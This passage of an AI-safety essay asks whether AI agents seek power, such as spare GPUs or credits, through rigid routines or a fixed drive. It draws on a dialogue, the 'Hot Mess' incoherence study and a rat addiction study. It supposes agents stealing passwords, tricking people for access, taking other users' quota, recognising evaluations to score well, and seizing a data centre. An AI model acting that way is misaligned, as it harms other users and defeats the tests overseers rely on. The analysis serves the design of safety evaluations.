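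The speakers in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, disagree about how likely this is. They imagine an AI that can carry out a six-month research project and ask whether it would also try to get extra GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for example by searching for passwords or tricking people into giving it access. One speaker, Matt, thinks the AI might work by combining habits learned from people. In that case, it could know how to take over GPUs but never consider doing so if nothing like that appeared in its training.

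The other speaker replies that original research constantly presents new obstacles, so the AI must have learned general ways of finding whatever it lacks. They add that parts of the research would differ more from its training than a search for GPUs would. Matt can't refute this but isn't convinced. He doubts that intuitions about which tasks are different predict how an AI will generalise. If the other speaker is right, removing a tool will give less protection as agents become more capable.

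*Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) makes a broader case that AIs relying on learned routines (amortized strategies) are probably much safer overall than planners. With enough computing power, a planner can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour. An AI that relies on learned routines tends to stay close to what it has done before and becomes less capable in unfamiliar situations.

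That conclusion assumes that the training data contains few dangerous solutions. If training has already reinforced power-seeking in an AI, staying close to its past behaviour does not make it safer. The essay also acknowledges that a network trained to produce quick answers might learn to plan internally, which could lead developers to overestimate its safety.

Routines also waste effort. An agent that gathers quota it can't use has less time for other actions, including more harmful ones. But taking the quota may itself be harmful, since other users lose it whether or not the agent uses it. A comment on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds that people often sabotage their own efforts and still control the earth.

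The theory in that title holds that more intelligent systems behave less consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of it by giving models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split the errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

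The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every attempt. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, inconsistency during long tasks might disrupt a rigid routine as well as a harmful plan.

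However, their measure can't distinguish a routine from a plan. Suppose a model should never take spare quota, and each attempt scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If it takes the quota 90% of the time, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 10% whether it is following a routine or carrying out a plan. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the related objection that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

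### A fixed drive with flexible methods

Many of the reasons to think rigidity is safer apply only if the AI's methods are rigid. An AI could instead have a fixed desire for power and plan flexibly to satisfy it. Turner predicts this outcome when he argues that training could make AIs seek power for its own sake. Carlsmith considers it a real possibility but sets it aside, because assessing it would require specific evidence about how AIs form their motives.

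Such an AI could have the agency and motivation that a pure routine lacks. It could weigh the risk of getting caught, so penalties might deter it, but it could also wait until the risk was low. Telling it that power wouldn't help with its task would make little difference, because it would want power anyway.

Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) produced something similar in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* Their rats had to solve a different puzzle each day to get cocaine. One puzzle required exactly four lever presses and then two wheel turns, and any mistake sent the rat back to the start. Even late in a session, the rats made correct responses only about 45% of the time, so they couldn't rely on a fixed routine.

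Over 20 days of puzzles, the rats nevertheless worked faster for the drug and took more of it in the first minute it was available. They also developed other signs of addiction, including continued drug use despite foot shocks. Twelve other rats solved similar puzzles for food and tried less when they were full, which suggests that the puzzles kept their behaviour goal-directed. The experiment shows that flexible behaviour can serve a strong drive. But Singer and colleagues never devalued the cocaine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drive would survive if the drug lost its appeal.

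Some AI systems already have a structure that could produce a fixed drive. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* describes game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which search through possible moves but use a learned estimate to judge the resulting positions. Suppose an agent planned this way, and its learned estimate still gave a high value to spare computing power after the agent had stopped needing it. The agent would then find new ways to get more.

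An AI might also have a habit of choosing certain kinds of plans. A comment on Turner's *Intrinsic power-seeking* suggests that an AI could seek too much power because doing so had worked so often. Such an AI would still be trying to complete its task and might change its approach if it noticed the bias. The second speaker in *Context-dependent consequentialism* makes a similar point about an AI that does research and was trained to favour a certain style of work. The AI might correct itself if the style were only a habit and it noticed that it was missing useful ideas, but it would probably keep a style that was part of its goal, even after discovering that the style got in the way of other goals.

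### Why a devaluation score doesn't limit the harm

A devaluation or contingency test can reveal a fixed drive but can't distinguish it from a routine, so two agents with the same score may differ greatly in the harm they could do. Suppose both request useless credits in 45% of jobs. When developers remove the request tool, one agent gets on with its work, so it may only have been wasting credits. The other looks for a colleague's password and could do serious damage.

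*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about training, where AIs with different motives can behave almost identically yet lead to very different outcomes once in use. To learn how far an agent would go, testers could block its usual method in a sealed environment and leave less acceptable methods available.

A low score doesn't show that an agent would do little harm either. A strategic agent might recognise the test and leave the credits alone. Even if it didn't recognise the test, a low score would show only that it ignores power when power is useless. An agent that planned to take over a data centre for some harmful goal could easily score low, because it would seek power only when power helped.
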